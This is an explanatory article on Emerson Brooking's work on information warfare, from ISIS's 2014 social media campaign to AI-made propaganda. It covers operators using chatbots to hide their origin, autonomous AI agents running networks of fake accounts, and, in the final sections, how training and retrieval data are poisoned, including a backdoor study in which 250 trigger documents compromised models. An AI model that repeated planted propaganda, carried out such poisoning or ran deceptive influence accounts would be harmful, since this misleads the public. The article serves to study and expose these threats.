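# Emerson T. Brooking on AI and information warfare

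## Brooking's career and his account of war on social media

Emerson T. Brooking is an American defence analyst who writes about information warfare, the use of information by states or armed groups to gain an advantage over an opponent. His best-known work is *LikeWar: The Weaponization of Social Media* (2018), which he wrote with P. W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America. The two argued that governments, militias and ordinary users had come to fight over attention on social media, and that these fights affect events offline. From 2019 Brooking worked at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which traces and exposes online propaganda and is part of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington.

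Much of his work concerns influence operations, which are organised, often covert efforts to shape what a chosen audience believes, discusses or does. The people who run them increasingly use generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request). They can use it to make deepfakes, which are AI-made audio, images or video that show a person saying or doing something they did not. Chatbots and other generative AI that writes text rely on language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text.

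### Career

Brooking earned a degree in political science and classical studies at the University of Pennsylvania. He began at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy institute, as a research associate working on defence budgets, strategy and relations between civilians and the military, and then became a research fellow. The Atlantic Council (2019), announcing his next job, said he was the youngest researcher in a generation to receive such a fellowship and had advised the National Security Council, the Joint Staff and US intelligence agencies on information warfare.

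Brooking joined DFRLab as a resident fellow in March 2019 to apply the lab's research to policy, and led a project on the integrity of the 2020 US election, according to an early DFRLab biography. From 2022 to 2023 he took leave to serve as a cyber policy adviser at the US Department of Defense, where he helped write its 2023 Cyber Strategy. He later became DFRLab's director of strategy and oversaw its efforts to expose and disrupt foreign information manipulation, according to the lab's page *Emerson T. Brooking*. The site still gave him that title in spring 2026, but by August 2026 it listed him as a former resident senior fellow.

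### The article and the fall of Mosul

Singer and Brooking first set out their argument in *War Goes Viral*, the cover story of The Atlantic in November 2016. They had spent more than a year tracking how online talk was connected to physical violence in dozens of conflicts. Their main case was the Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist group that overran northern Iraq in 2014. Armies usually try to hide an invasion, but ISIS announced this one on Twitter under the hashtag #AllEyesOnISIS.

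ISIS members posted news of each town they captured, along with staged photographs that made a ragtag force in pickup trucks look formidable and images of what had happened to people who fought back. Supporters abroad spread much of this material. They could follow the advance on a smartphone app that ISIS had built, and if they linked their own accounts, the app posted for them. J. M. Berger, a researcher on extremism at George Washington University, counted as many as 40,000 tweets from the app in a single day as the fighters closed in on Mosul. Automated accounts made small skirmishes look like major victories. News reports from the region filled with ISIS successes and atrocities, nobody had time to separate the true stories from the false ones, and each new post added to the impression that northern Iraq had already collapsed.

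Mosul then fell to about 1,500 ISIS fighters, most of them carrying small arms. The city had 1.8 million people and a garrison of 25,000 equipped with American Abrams tanks and Black Hawk helicopters. The fighters routed the garrison and seized weapons and about 2,300 Humvees. Singer and Brooking argue that reports of the enemy's speed and ferocity had disoriented the defenders. They compared the rout with the fall of France in 1940, when German forces used radio to coordinate tanks and planes and to spread fear beyond the front line.

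Singer and Brooking's article does not show that ISIS's propaganda caused the Iraqi defeat. They give figures for how much ISIS sent out and how lopsided the defeat was, but they don't estimate how many Iraqi soldiers saw the posts or compare units that saw them with units that did not. They also acknowledge that low morale and long-standing corruption had already weakened the garrison. The propaganda may have caused the weakened garrison to flee, or the garrison might have collapsed anyway.

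Their explanation of why such messages spread is better supported. ISIS worked much like a marketing firm, trying many small things in the expectation that a few would succeed. The terrorism analyst Charlie Winter counted nearly 1,150 batches of ISIS propaganda from 35 media units in one month. The group also planned for press coverage. Its video of the murder of the journalist James Foley cut to black as the killing began, which made it easier for news outlets to share.

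Singer and Brooking argued that accuracy had little to do with what spread on social media, citing research on homophily, the tendency to listen to people like oneself. In 11.5 million tweets about the Israeli-Palestinian fighting of November 2012, only 10 percent of the conversation took place between supporters of opposing sides. A study of five years of Facebook activity found that people believed and shared a story when it fitted what they already thought and when friends had already shared it. Because users pass material on as well as read it, they concluded, social media has made many people "participants in, as well as observers of, conflict". One such participant was Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who joined ISIS. His online recruiting reportedly put him third on the kill list of the coalition fighting the group, and a missile killed him in 2015 after he clicked on a compromised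 link.

Singer and Brooking expected states to follow, and thought some already had. Governments in Russia, Turkey and Venezuela were using trolls and bots to confuse opponents and rally their own citizens. Singer and Brooking warned that a government can lose control of a crowd it has stirred up. When an international tribunal rejected many of China's claims in the South China Sea in July 2016, Chinese users posted hundreds of thousands of angry comments, many of them calling for war, and party censors worked overtime to restrain them.

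### What the book added

*LikeWar*, published in October 2018, described the Mosul case in stronger language. In a passage quoted in Concordiam's *'War by other memes'*, Singer and Brooking wrote that the hashtag topped the trends on Arabic Twitter and "took on the power of an invisible artillery bombardment" ahead of the advancing force.

The larger addition was an account of the platforms themselves. In Defense One's *Winning "Like War"*, an interview from the month of publication, Singer, speaking without Brooking, described social media as a battlefield that for-profit companies built and run. He said their systems reward virality rather than truth or morality, so people who learn what the platforms reward gain an advantage whether or not they tell the truth. Facts are easier to find than ever, but a mass of popular falsehoods can bury them. A handful of technology executives who never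 sought the role set the rules, and their decisions now affect battles, terrorist recruitment and elections. Singer contrasted groups that push out tens of thousands of messages and learn from the response with American officials who argue over PowerPoint slides to find one perfect message. Steve Leonard, a former US military strategist who reviewed the book for the Modern War Institute at West Point, listed its ingredients of an effective campaign as narrative, emotion, authenticity, community and inundation.

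In a later essay carried by the Palestinian newspaper Al-Quds, Singer and Brooking defined LikeWar as "a political and military competition for command of attention". It targets the people who use networks, whereas hackers in a cyberwar break into the networks themselves. They treat attention as power because accounts of military action reach a worldwide audience almost at once, and the resulting arguments shape public opinion, supply intelligence to anyone watching, and influence what diplomats and commanders decide.

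The Gaza fighting of November 2012 shows how a state can use the same methods. Singer and Brooking's *LikeWar* begins its account with Ahmed al-Jabari, a Hamas commander who had survived five assassination attempts before Israel killed him on 14 November as he drove down a residential street in Gaza City. The Israeli military announced its operation with a tweet. Over the following days it posted videos of its strikes and infographics to Twitter, Facebook, Flickr and Tumblr, and the military wing of Hamas answered online. Both sides could reach the same audience, and anyone abroad could take a side by sharing the material. By the Gaza war of 2014, Israel had war rooms where students and soldiers argued with Palestinian sympathisers, and the two sides' rival hashtags were used some 5 million times.

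Both sides plainly fought in public, but it is harder to show how much this changed the fighting or whether either side won or lost anything by it. *Gaza Conflict and Role of Social Media* (2012), a commentary published by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore within weeks of the 2012 operation, called the claims of a revolution dubious and described social media's influence as "significantly more limited".

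The book also went well beyond armed conflict, covering domestic politics and making some forecasts about AI. In *LikeWar*, a review for the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, Swaney (2019) thought the book's treatment of domestic politics broke new ground by arguing that candidates and activists manipulate audiences online much as armed groups do, and that the tactics that win a peaceful campaign differ little from those that win a violent conflict.

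### Is it war?

Reviewers with military backgrounds mostly liked the book but doubted its largest claim. Swaney, an analyst at the National Defense University, called social media "a seismic shift for military strategy" but was not persuaded that it had changed the nature of war. Many theorists, following Carl von Clausewitz, hold that war's nature, organised violence for political ends, stays the same even as its character, the way people fight, changes with each new technology. Singer and Brooking invoke Clausewitz, and Swaney agreed that social media fits comfortably within Clausewitz's account of war as a continuation of politics. But if that account already covers the use of social media in war, such use is poor evidence that war's nature has changed.

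Leonard asked whether social media amounted to a "revolution in military affairs", the phrase analysts use when a technology, such as the railway or the telegraph, transforms what armies can do. He had no doubt that social media had influenced conflict, but wrote that whether it had revolutionised warfare "remains unanswered, at least for now". He thought the answer might change soon. Schake (2018), in *Social Media as War?*, found the book less about warfare than about the effect of social media on society in general.

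The sharpest objection came from the political scientist Brandon Valeriano. In *LikeWar but Not Quite War*, he compared the thesis to earlier claims that steam, electricity and balloons would transform war. He objected to using Mosul as a preview of future conflict, and pointed out that Singer and Brooking also discuss France in 1940. That comparison weakens their argument somewhat, because if an army could collapse in panic long before Twitter existed, panic at Mosul does not by itself show that Twitter was the cause. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly was blunter in its review, *LikeWar*, calling the book an "overwrought jeremiad".

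Other reviewers were more generous. Geltzer (2018), in *How War Went Viral*, praised the book for raising the question of what counts as war, and disclosed an affiliation with Singer's think tank. Cotter (2025), in *Book Review*, recommended the book to soldiers as a guide to recognising threats on social media. The review appeared in the journal of the US Army's special operations forces.

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "war". If war requires violence, then most of what Singer and Brooking describe is propaganda, recruitment or politics, some of it used to support violence. Whatever the label, their claim about attention depends on whether an organised campaign can take over what people talk about. Their evidence in 2018 that one can do so consisted mainly of striking cases.

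### Measuring a campaign's hold on attention

Eight years later, three researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina measured it for one Russian campaign. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) asked whether fabricated stories change what people discuss and search for, rather than what they believe. Earlier studies of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake social media accounts, had found no change in attitudes or votes. Warren and colleagues argue that those studies compared people who saw the original messages with people who did not, and so could miss anyone who came across the story second-hand.

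Microsoft named the campaign Storm-1516. Its operators invent a story, post it online, and pay influencers with large followings to spread it until genuine users repeat it unprompted. Researchers call this narrative laundering. Bloomberg has counted more than 190 such stories since August 2023, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026); many are styled as news reports, with forged documents and false witnesses, and their makers use AI to process the audio and video. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) notes that the campaign has been publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence.

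Warren and colleagues studied 11 stories from July 2023 to December 2024, all alleging that Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskyy or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought luxuries such as yachts, a French vineyard or a Bugatti. The subject made measurement easier. Linvill told Tech Policy Press that nobody was using the word "Cartier" in connection with Zelenskyy before the Russians did, and that nobody could discuss the jewellery story without it (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*).

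For each story the team calculated what share of posts on X about the couple contained its keywords, week by week, from four weeks before its release to four weeks after. They did the same with Google searches. Eleven stories over nine weeks gave 99 observations for each measure, to which they fitted the equation

share(i, t) = a(i) + B0·Week0 + B1·Week1 + B2·Week2 + B3·Week3 + B4·Week4 + error

Here a(i) is the normal level for story i in the four weeks before release, and each B is the average rise above that level in a given week. They also used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort a random sample of 40,000 posts by whether they implied that Zelenskyy was corrupt. The share of posts implying this would have stayed flat if the new stories had merely replaced other accusations.

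| | Posts on X with the story's keywords | Posts on X implying corruption | Google searches with the story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal level | under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | +7.6* | +6.8* | +5.3* |
| 1 week later | +0.9* | −0.6 | +2.5* |
| 2 weeks later | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8* |
| 3 weeks later | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| 4 weeks later | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

*Changes are in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.*

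In the week of release, about one in thirteen posts about the couple mentioned the invented purchase, and the share of posts discussing corruption rose from roughly 10 percent to 17 percent, an increase that was gone a week later. Averaged over the 78 weeks, 11 such bursts add about one percentage point to a base of 10 percent, which Warren and colleagues express as a 10 percent increase. The operators had to keep supplying stories to keep a subject in view, and in this period they released about one a week across all topics. That fits Singer's point about inundation better than the idea of a single devastating hashtag.

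The causal reading assumes that no other event pushed up the same keywords in the same weeks. That is easy to accept for keywords about a Bugatti but harder for those about corruption in general, which also spiked at times when Storm-1516 wasn't involved. The keyword counts include people who disputed a story as well as those who spread it. The language model's labels matched those of human coders on 73 percent of 299 test posts, but it missed about two in five of the posts the coders had marked as implying corruption. Fake accounts could have inflated the totals, but the results held or grew when the team removed the fifth of users with the fewest followers. The team's estimate that the whole campaign accounted for 7 to 10 percent of the discussion on its chosen topics is more speculative, because the 11 stories were only 17 percent of its known output and the rest may have been less successful.

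This is much better evidence about attention than Mosul is. It has no bearing on whether online messages can rout a garrison, and it does not show that the stories changed any policy. Warren and colleagues suggest that the stories could do so because politicians who see a subject everywhere may take it to reflect their supporters' views. Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story soon after its release while arguing against aid to Ukraine. Fact-checkers examined nearly all 11 stories, often quickly, but over the whole period posts rebutting the corruption charge made up 0.3 percent of the discussion of Zelenskyy, while posts supporting it made up 10.3 percent.

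## Forecasts of AI-made propaganda and how they have held up

The campaigns in *LikeWar* mostly depended on human labour. People wrote the messages, and simple automated accounts repeated them. Singer and Brooking expected AI to take over much of this work. In *The Machines That Will Fight the Social Media Wars of Tomorrow*, a book excerpt on the technology site Gizmodo, they forecast that "highly intelligent, inscrutable algorithms" would fight the information conflicts of the future. In interviews around the book's release, Singer made most of the remarks about AI.

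Singer and Brooking's forecasts cover whether someone can make AI propaganda cheaply, whether it reaches people, and whether it changes minds or votes. They were largely right about production. The evidence on distribution is mixed, and there is little sign so far of the persuasive power they feared.

### What they predicted in 2018

The forecasts were based on neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large numbers of examples. Singer and Brooking wrote that such a network could imitate a voice fairly well from a minute of recordings and almost perfectly from a few hours. Their example was Lyrebird, a start-up that in 2017 released a fake conversation between Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Other researchers had used a webcam to make an old recording of George W. Bush copy a test subject's expressions in real time. Another system produced photorealistic images of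 volcanoes from a single keyword. Singer and Brooking expected that users could eventually create a convincing picture of any person or scene they could imagine. Because such pictures would be new rather than altered copies, many of the old ways of spotting a forgery would fail.

Their boldest predictions were about MADCOMs, or "machine-driven communications tools", which are chatbots that have no script and learn to talk by studying millions or billions of conversations. They thought people would soon be unable to tell these chatbots from human users. They also thought a network of fake accounts could push a topic up a platform's rankings by holding realistic conversations with one another. Given enough data on voters, the software could write a story tailored to each resident of a country, and in a crisis it would always respond first.

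They also expected the platforms to use AI in defence. Google had announced in late 2017 that its systems caught 80 percent of the violent extremist videos uploaded to YouTube before any user flagged them. Speaking alone, Singer went further, telling OODA Loop, a technology and security site, that both sides would probably be AI in future, one inventing people and information and the other trying to police the network. In December 2018, Princeton Alumni Weekly quoted him describing a future of "AI versus AI with humans in the middle". He was also wary of the companies' faith in AI. In a joint interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said that technology firms always answer their problems with new technology, which then creates new problems.

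Brooking's own prediction was narrower in Fresh Air's *The 'Weaponization' Of Social Media* (2018). He said operators were increasingly creating automated accounts and leaving them dormant with a history of harmless posts. Platforms would find it much harder to recognise these accounts as fake when they became active months or years later.

### Fake voices, pictures and videos

The production forecast came true within six years. In the DFRLab report *Apocalypse later?*, Brooking's colleagues Jackson and Conroy (2024) wrote that anyone could fake a voice for pennies from a few minutes of recordings. By then, fake recordings had appeared of Joe Biden urging New Hampshire voters to sit out their primary and of a Slovak candidate discussing election fraud.

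These fakes did less damage than many people had feared. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* reports that the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, found 215 cases of deepfake election disinformation in the 50 countries with competitive national elections in 2024. That is about four per country, although the count leaves out any cases that nobody reported. Jackson and Conroy observed that audiences treated most deepfakes more like memes than like evidence. Microsoft's analysts reported in August 2024 that many operators had returned to older tricks such as simple edits, misleading captions and borrowed logos. Crude fakes can spread widely without generative AI, as a video altered to make Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, look drunk did in 2020.

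In August 2024 Trump used the existence of AI fakes to dismiss a real photograph. He claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake the crowd at one of her rallies, though thousands of people had seen the crowd. Singer and Brooking had concentrated on the opposite problem, fakes that people would take for real.

Jackson and Conroy based their assessment on nine interviews, a wider survey and an expert forum in January 2024. Survey respondents rated hypothetical threats by likelihood and impact, and rated none as both highly likely and highly damaging. Several likely threats could do moderate harm, including AI-written clickbait sites and a deepfake released shortly before the vote. These ratings are forecasts, since the report appeared less than three weeks before the US election and most of the research took place long before that. Most respondents also thought election violence fed partly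 by AI-made content was likely, and Jackson and Conroy wrote that its impact could be catastrophic, though they added that Americans did not need AI to start it. This does not fit easily with the finding that no threat was both highly likely and highly damaging.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence from the elections of 2023 and 2024 and concluded that forecasters had overestimated AI's influence on who won. Much of their argument is that an extra political message has almost no effect, so making messages more cheaply won't win many votes. One analysis they cite pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate, as did nine further experiments by the same researchers. In another study, researchers removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six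 weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or how favourably people saw the candidates.

Most of these experiments tested ordinary campaign messages from before generative AI was widely available, so they cannot rule out a future system that persuades better. Simon and Altay also confined their review to national elections, mainly in democracies. One of Jackson and Conroy's interviewees pointed out that a stadium full of people could decide the US election, so even an average effect near zero can matter in a very close race.

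Singer and Brooking's central concern was attention, which is easier to influence than votes. The Clemson study of Russian stories about Zelenskyy found large but brief effects on what people discussed. Singer and Brooking also imagined machines that shape how people think so thoroughly that they control the world without having to revolt, but the election research has found nothing close to that.

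### Chatbots that pass for people

Singer and Brooking wrote in 2018 that "Russified English" had helped them identify some fake accounts, and that such clues would soon disappear. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators trying to remove those clues. The operators, who were promoting a supposed research body called the International Burke Institute with an address in Israel, wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. The comments appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn.

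The operators gave themselves away in parts of the institute's website that ChatGPT had not helped write. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light that a translation program had probably left in place. Much of the site was plagiarised. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, about migration policy, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. The site also published an index of national sovereignty that presented Russia favourably.

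The operation's posts typically drew few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI thought the infrastructure mattered more than the audience, because the operators had built a credible-looking institution that they could expand later. The summary of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* goes further than OpenAI's evidence when it credits ChatGPT with building the institute itself. OpenAI's models wrote neither the articles nor the country reports. The operators may have used other companies' AI for some of that work, which OpenAI would have trouble detecting.

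In September 2026, the New York Times reported a case that came much closer to the MADCOM forecast. According to *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and quickly filled them with false posts about politics. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, including coordinating the accounts' messages. Because the agents could open new accounts themselves, their operators had less need for the dormant accounts Brooking had described.

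Frenkel and colleagues called these campaigns crude. The campaigns show that software can now run a network of fake people with very little human help, but not that real users found those people convincing. Older obstacles to distribution also remain. Jackson and Conroy noted that by 2024 Americans had received so many political text messages that they had begun to treat them like spam. One of their interviewees said of automated phone calls, "Unless AI can pretend to be your brother, the call doesn't matter."

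Most of the progress toward the forecast of a personal story for every resident has been in producing the messages. Campaign workers told Jackson and Conroy that they were excited about using AI to write many versions of a message for different groups. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported on leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. But studies have had mixed results on whether tailoring a political message makes it more persuasive. In one experiment, headlines written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did slightly worse than human ones until people lightly edited them, though newer models may do better.

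The prediction about crises is harder to dismiss. Some of the experts Jackson and Conroy consulted worried that in an emergency, a flood of rumours could arrive before reliable news, which takes time to produce. The rumours could be dangerous if they moved only a small group, such as armed militia members, even without persuading the public at large.

Researchers still differ on whether AI has made propaganda better as well as more plentiful. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report from the network analysis firm Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) wrote that specialists had expected AI to make campaigns more sophisticated. But Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found gains in speed and scale in the cases they examined, and called the output "AI slop". In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an October analysis for Lawfare, DiResta (2026) wrote that generative AI can raise both quantity and quality, but that it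 is still unclear whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

DiResta also described how Iranian state propagandists had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write up the thinking behind their campaigns and to help organise the Supreme Leader's funeral. Singer and Brooking had not discussed this kind of use in their account of MADCOMs. It is office work rather than impersonation, and it may save a propaganda agency time even if the public never reads what the chatbot wrote.

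### AI against AI

Singer was right that both sides would use AI, but people still do much of the defensive work. Automated detection has been unreliable. Participants in Jackson and Conroy's research described some tools as "less accurate than a coin flip" and feared that platforms would remove genuine recordings by mistake. Jackson and Conroy recommended that investigators keep using signals that don't depend on a post's content, such as patterns in account behavior. Those signals work whether or not a machine wrote the text.

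The operators' use of AI can also help investigators. OpenAI uncovered the whole Burke Institute operation after examining some AI-written social media posts, because the people behind it had relied on a service that OpenAI controls. Investigators lose that advantage when operators download a model and run it themselves. The Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns used freely available Chinese models, and in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards.

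Singer's doubts about the platforms have held up. He told Defense One that extremists were already using deliberate typos to get past AI filters. He also warned OODA Loop that companies had mixed motives, because the same chatbots used to deceive people are useful for marketing. Jackson and Conroy found that by 2024 platforms were promoting their own generative AI features after laying off trust and safety staff.

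### The 2026 midterms

Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported in October that Russia had been the most aggressive foreign government online before the US midterm elections of November 2026, with China and Iran also active. All three had used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad, but it was unclear whether they were using those methods on the midterms. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said the tools could help foreign operators choose which audiences to target. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, a Russia-linked video on 20 October, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct.

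Help choosing audiences could ease the distribution problem a little, since a message does better among receptive people. That does not show that any of this material changed votes, and the experiments Simon and Altay cite suggest any effects would be small.

The forecasts in *LikeWar* are mainly about covert foreign operations that use machines posing as people, so they are less useful for understanding what American politicians do openly. The campaign workers whom Jackson and Conroy interviewed wanted to use AI in their own messages to voters, and Trump made his false claim about Harris's crowd under his own name. Simon and Altay concluded that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms had mattered much more in recent national elections than AI had.

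### Brooking on the future of AI

In early 2026, the Atlantic Council published its technology experts' views on how AI would develop over the next decade. Brooking said that AI had improved exponentially because developers had given it exponentially more processing power and energy. He argued that this could not continue indefinitely and that "soon there will be something that feels like a ceiling".

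Brooking is surely right that power and money are finite, but his forecast is hard to test because he gave no date and did not define the ceiling.

Brooking thought the context window, the amount of information a model can work with at one time, was the sign to watch. By his figures, it held about 4,000 characters when ChatGPT launched, 100,000 a year later, and up to 2 million in some popular models by early 2026. (Developers usually count in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It grew 25-fold in the first year and 20-fold over roughly the next two, so growth had already slowed. Brooking considered even 2 million very small, and said that renewed exponential growth might put developers on a path to artificial general intelligence. But the measure is clearly limited, because a model can take in more text without reasoning any better about it. He also advised watching the companies'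 financing and energy costs, since trouble with either could change the course of AI development.

Brooking worried more about access. An assistant that could help with every aspect of daily life would use a lot of energy and cost a lot of money, so developers might build "exquisite systems" that only a few people could use. Propagandists may not need such systems, since the agents that ran fake accounts for Iran and China in 2026 used models that anyone could download for free.

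## Propaganda that reaches people through AI models

Propaganda can also reach people inside a chatbot's answer, and they may never see the site it came from. In January 2026, Brooking predicted that this would become a mainstream issue within the year. He made the prediction in "AI poisoning goes mainstream", his entry in *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026*, a collection by Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues. AI poisoning, also called LLM grooming, means placing material where AI models will learn from it or retrieve it, to change their answers.

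His main example was the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has republished millions of articles for readers in more than eighty countries. The sites produce little original content and copy Russian state media and Telegram channels, relying heavily on machine translation. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates online propaganda, ties the network to TigerWeb, an IT firm in Crimea, in its summary *“Pravda” Network*.

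Brooking wrote that no human will ever read most of these articles, and that they seem meant for web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI developers. People increasingly ask AI about current events. Training data, the text a language model learns from before its release, lags behind events by about two years, so he expected the effects of these campaigns to start appearing more often in 2026. He added that nobody can reliably audit what a deployed model contains. People can't see this online disinformation, he wrote, unlike the kind DFRLab had spent a decade exposing.

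Brooking is inferring whom the articles are for. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. The remark shows that Russian propagandists had thought of the idea, but it doesn't establish why Pravda's operators publish so much.

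### Training and retrieval

An article can reach a chatbot's users through training, which takes months or years. A site publishes the article and a crawler saves a copy. Many developers take their text from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases roughly 2 billion pages a month. They filter out duplicates, spam and sometimes whole sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a European model whose developers removed Pravda's sites. A model learns from the text that remains after filtering and may later repeat some of it.

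The article can fail to influence the model at any of these stages. The crawler may miss it or save a blank page, the filter may delete it, or the model may be trained on it once among billions of pages without its answers changing. If the article does affect the model, the developer has no simple way to remove that effect after release.

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers within hours through retrieval, in which the chatbot fetches web pages when a user asks a question. A site publishes an article containing a false claim, a search engine indexes it, and the chatbot fetches it and repeats the claim. This fails if better sources rank higher or if the chatbot recognises the claim as false. It is also much easier to correct than a false claim learned in training, because a developer can block the site and change the next answer without retraining the model.

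### Wikipedia, Community Notes and chatbots

Brooking wrote that the strategy was working, and cited *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a study by Amaury Lesplingart and Valentin Châtelet that DFRLab and CheckFirst had published in March 2025. They found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly four-fifths were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and 133 were in English. Many of the pages were biographies or chronologies of the war in Ukraine.

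Wikipedia matters because developers train models on it. But a model trained on a Wikipedia page learns from the sentence an editor wrote, not the article it links to, and Lesplingart and Châtelet did not report how many of those sentences were false.

They also found links to Pravda sites in 153 Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to misleading posts. Most debunked the network's claims. About 110 gave evidence against a claim, and about 70 called the content fake or fabricated. Brooking's forecast lists the notes alongside Wikipedia and chatbots as places where Pravda articles had turned up, but omits that most of the notes were warnings.

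Lesplingart and Châtelet ran a small test of whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity would warn users about Pravda material. None did, even when their sources included reports exposing the network. Gemini repeated an unverified claim that EU leaders had rejected a plan for military aid to Ukraine. This is evidence that Pravda material could reach chatbot answers through retrieval, but the frequency can't be estimated without a count of the questions asked.

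### The audit of Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 DFRLab paper that lists Brooking as a contributor, examines propaganda in AI training data. The lab searched Common Crawl, a web archive, for pages from known propaganda sites. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site, and a year later it held roughly 40,000. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. Even if all 40,000 had appeared in a single monthly release, they would have made up only about one page in 50,000.

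The lab then looked for signs that a model had learned such material. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, so it simply continues whatever text it receives. The investigators entered the opening of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest.

| Material | Copies in Common Crawl | Result with the Meta model |
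|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English-language site | 37 in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | No test possible |
| RT article on "biolabs", January 2023 | At least 17 in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No trace found |
| Glassbridge news pages | Many pages, but no article text in those checked | No trace found |
| Chinese state broadcaster's press release | Text present | Almost word for word |

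The article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab thought the model could recite it because Common Crawl had saved it so many times. Common Crawl had also saved many pages from Reliable Russian News, which belongs to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have learned from them without memorising any passage well enough to repeat it.

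Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other labels. Its sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in a reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code, so it saved empty pages. Press releases on the same sites load without JavaScript, and the model could reproduce one that promoted a Chinese documentary about the Iraq War.

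The lab could not test Pravda, the most important case for Brooking's forecast, because the Meta model's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda had published most of its articles. The audit shows that Pravda's pages are in an archive that developers use, and that text from some other state media passed from the web into a model, but it provides no evidence that any model has learned from Pravda.

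DFRLab nevertheless wrote that Pravda's presence "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is too confident, given that nearly 10,000 pages of Reliable Russian News left no trace that the lab could find. Even the RT result is limited, because a model that can finish an article from its opening might still answer correctly when asked whether the laboratories exist.

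### What planted text does to a model

Brooking's forecast and the DFRLab audit both cite an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Brooking took it to show that traces of faulty data can poison even very large models. DFRLab wrote that as few as 250 malicious documents could compromise such a model's answers.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. They added 100, 250 or 500 altered documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained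 on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

This is an important security result, but it concerns triggered misbehaviour rather than false beliefs. Little else in the training data affects how a model responds to a rare trigger phrase, whereas a false story about Ukraine has to outweigh everything else in the data about the war. Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents would be enough for that, or whether the effect survives the later training that makes a model into a chatbot. Thirteen billion parameters is also small next to the 405 billion of the model in DFRLab's own audit.

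In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text in training data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often the resulting models preferred the favoured company. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text making up 0.001 percent of the training data raised that rate from 52.5 percent to 63.7 percent. After the model was also trained to follow instructions, the gap between it and a model trained without the planted text shrank to about two percentage points. They also estimated that ordinary filtering would discard about 19 in 20 pages carrying such text.

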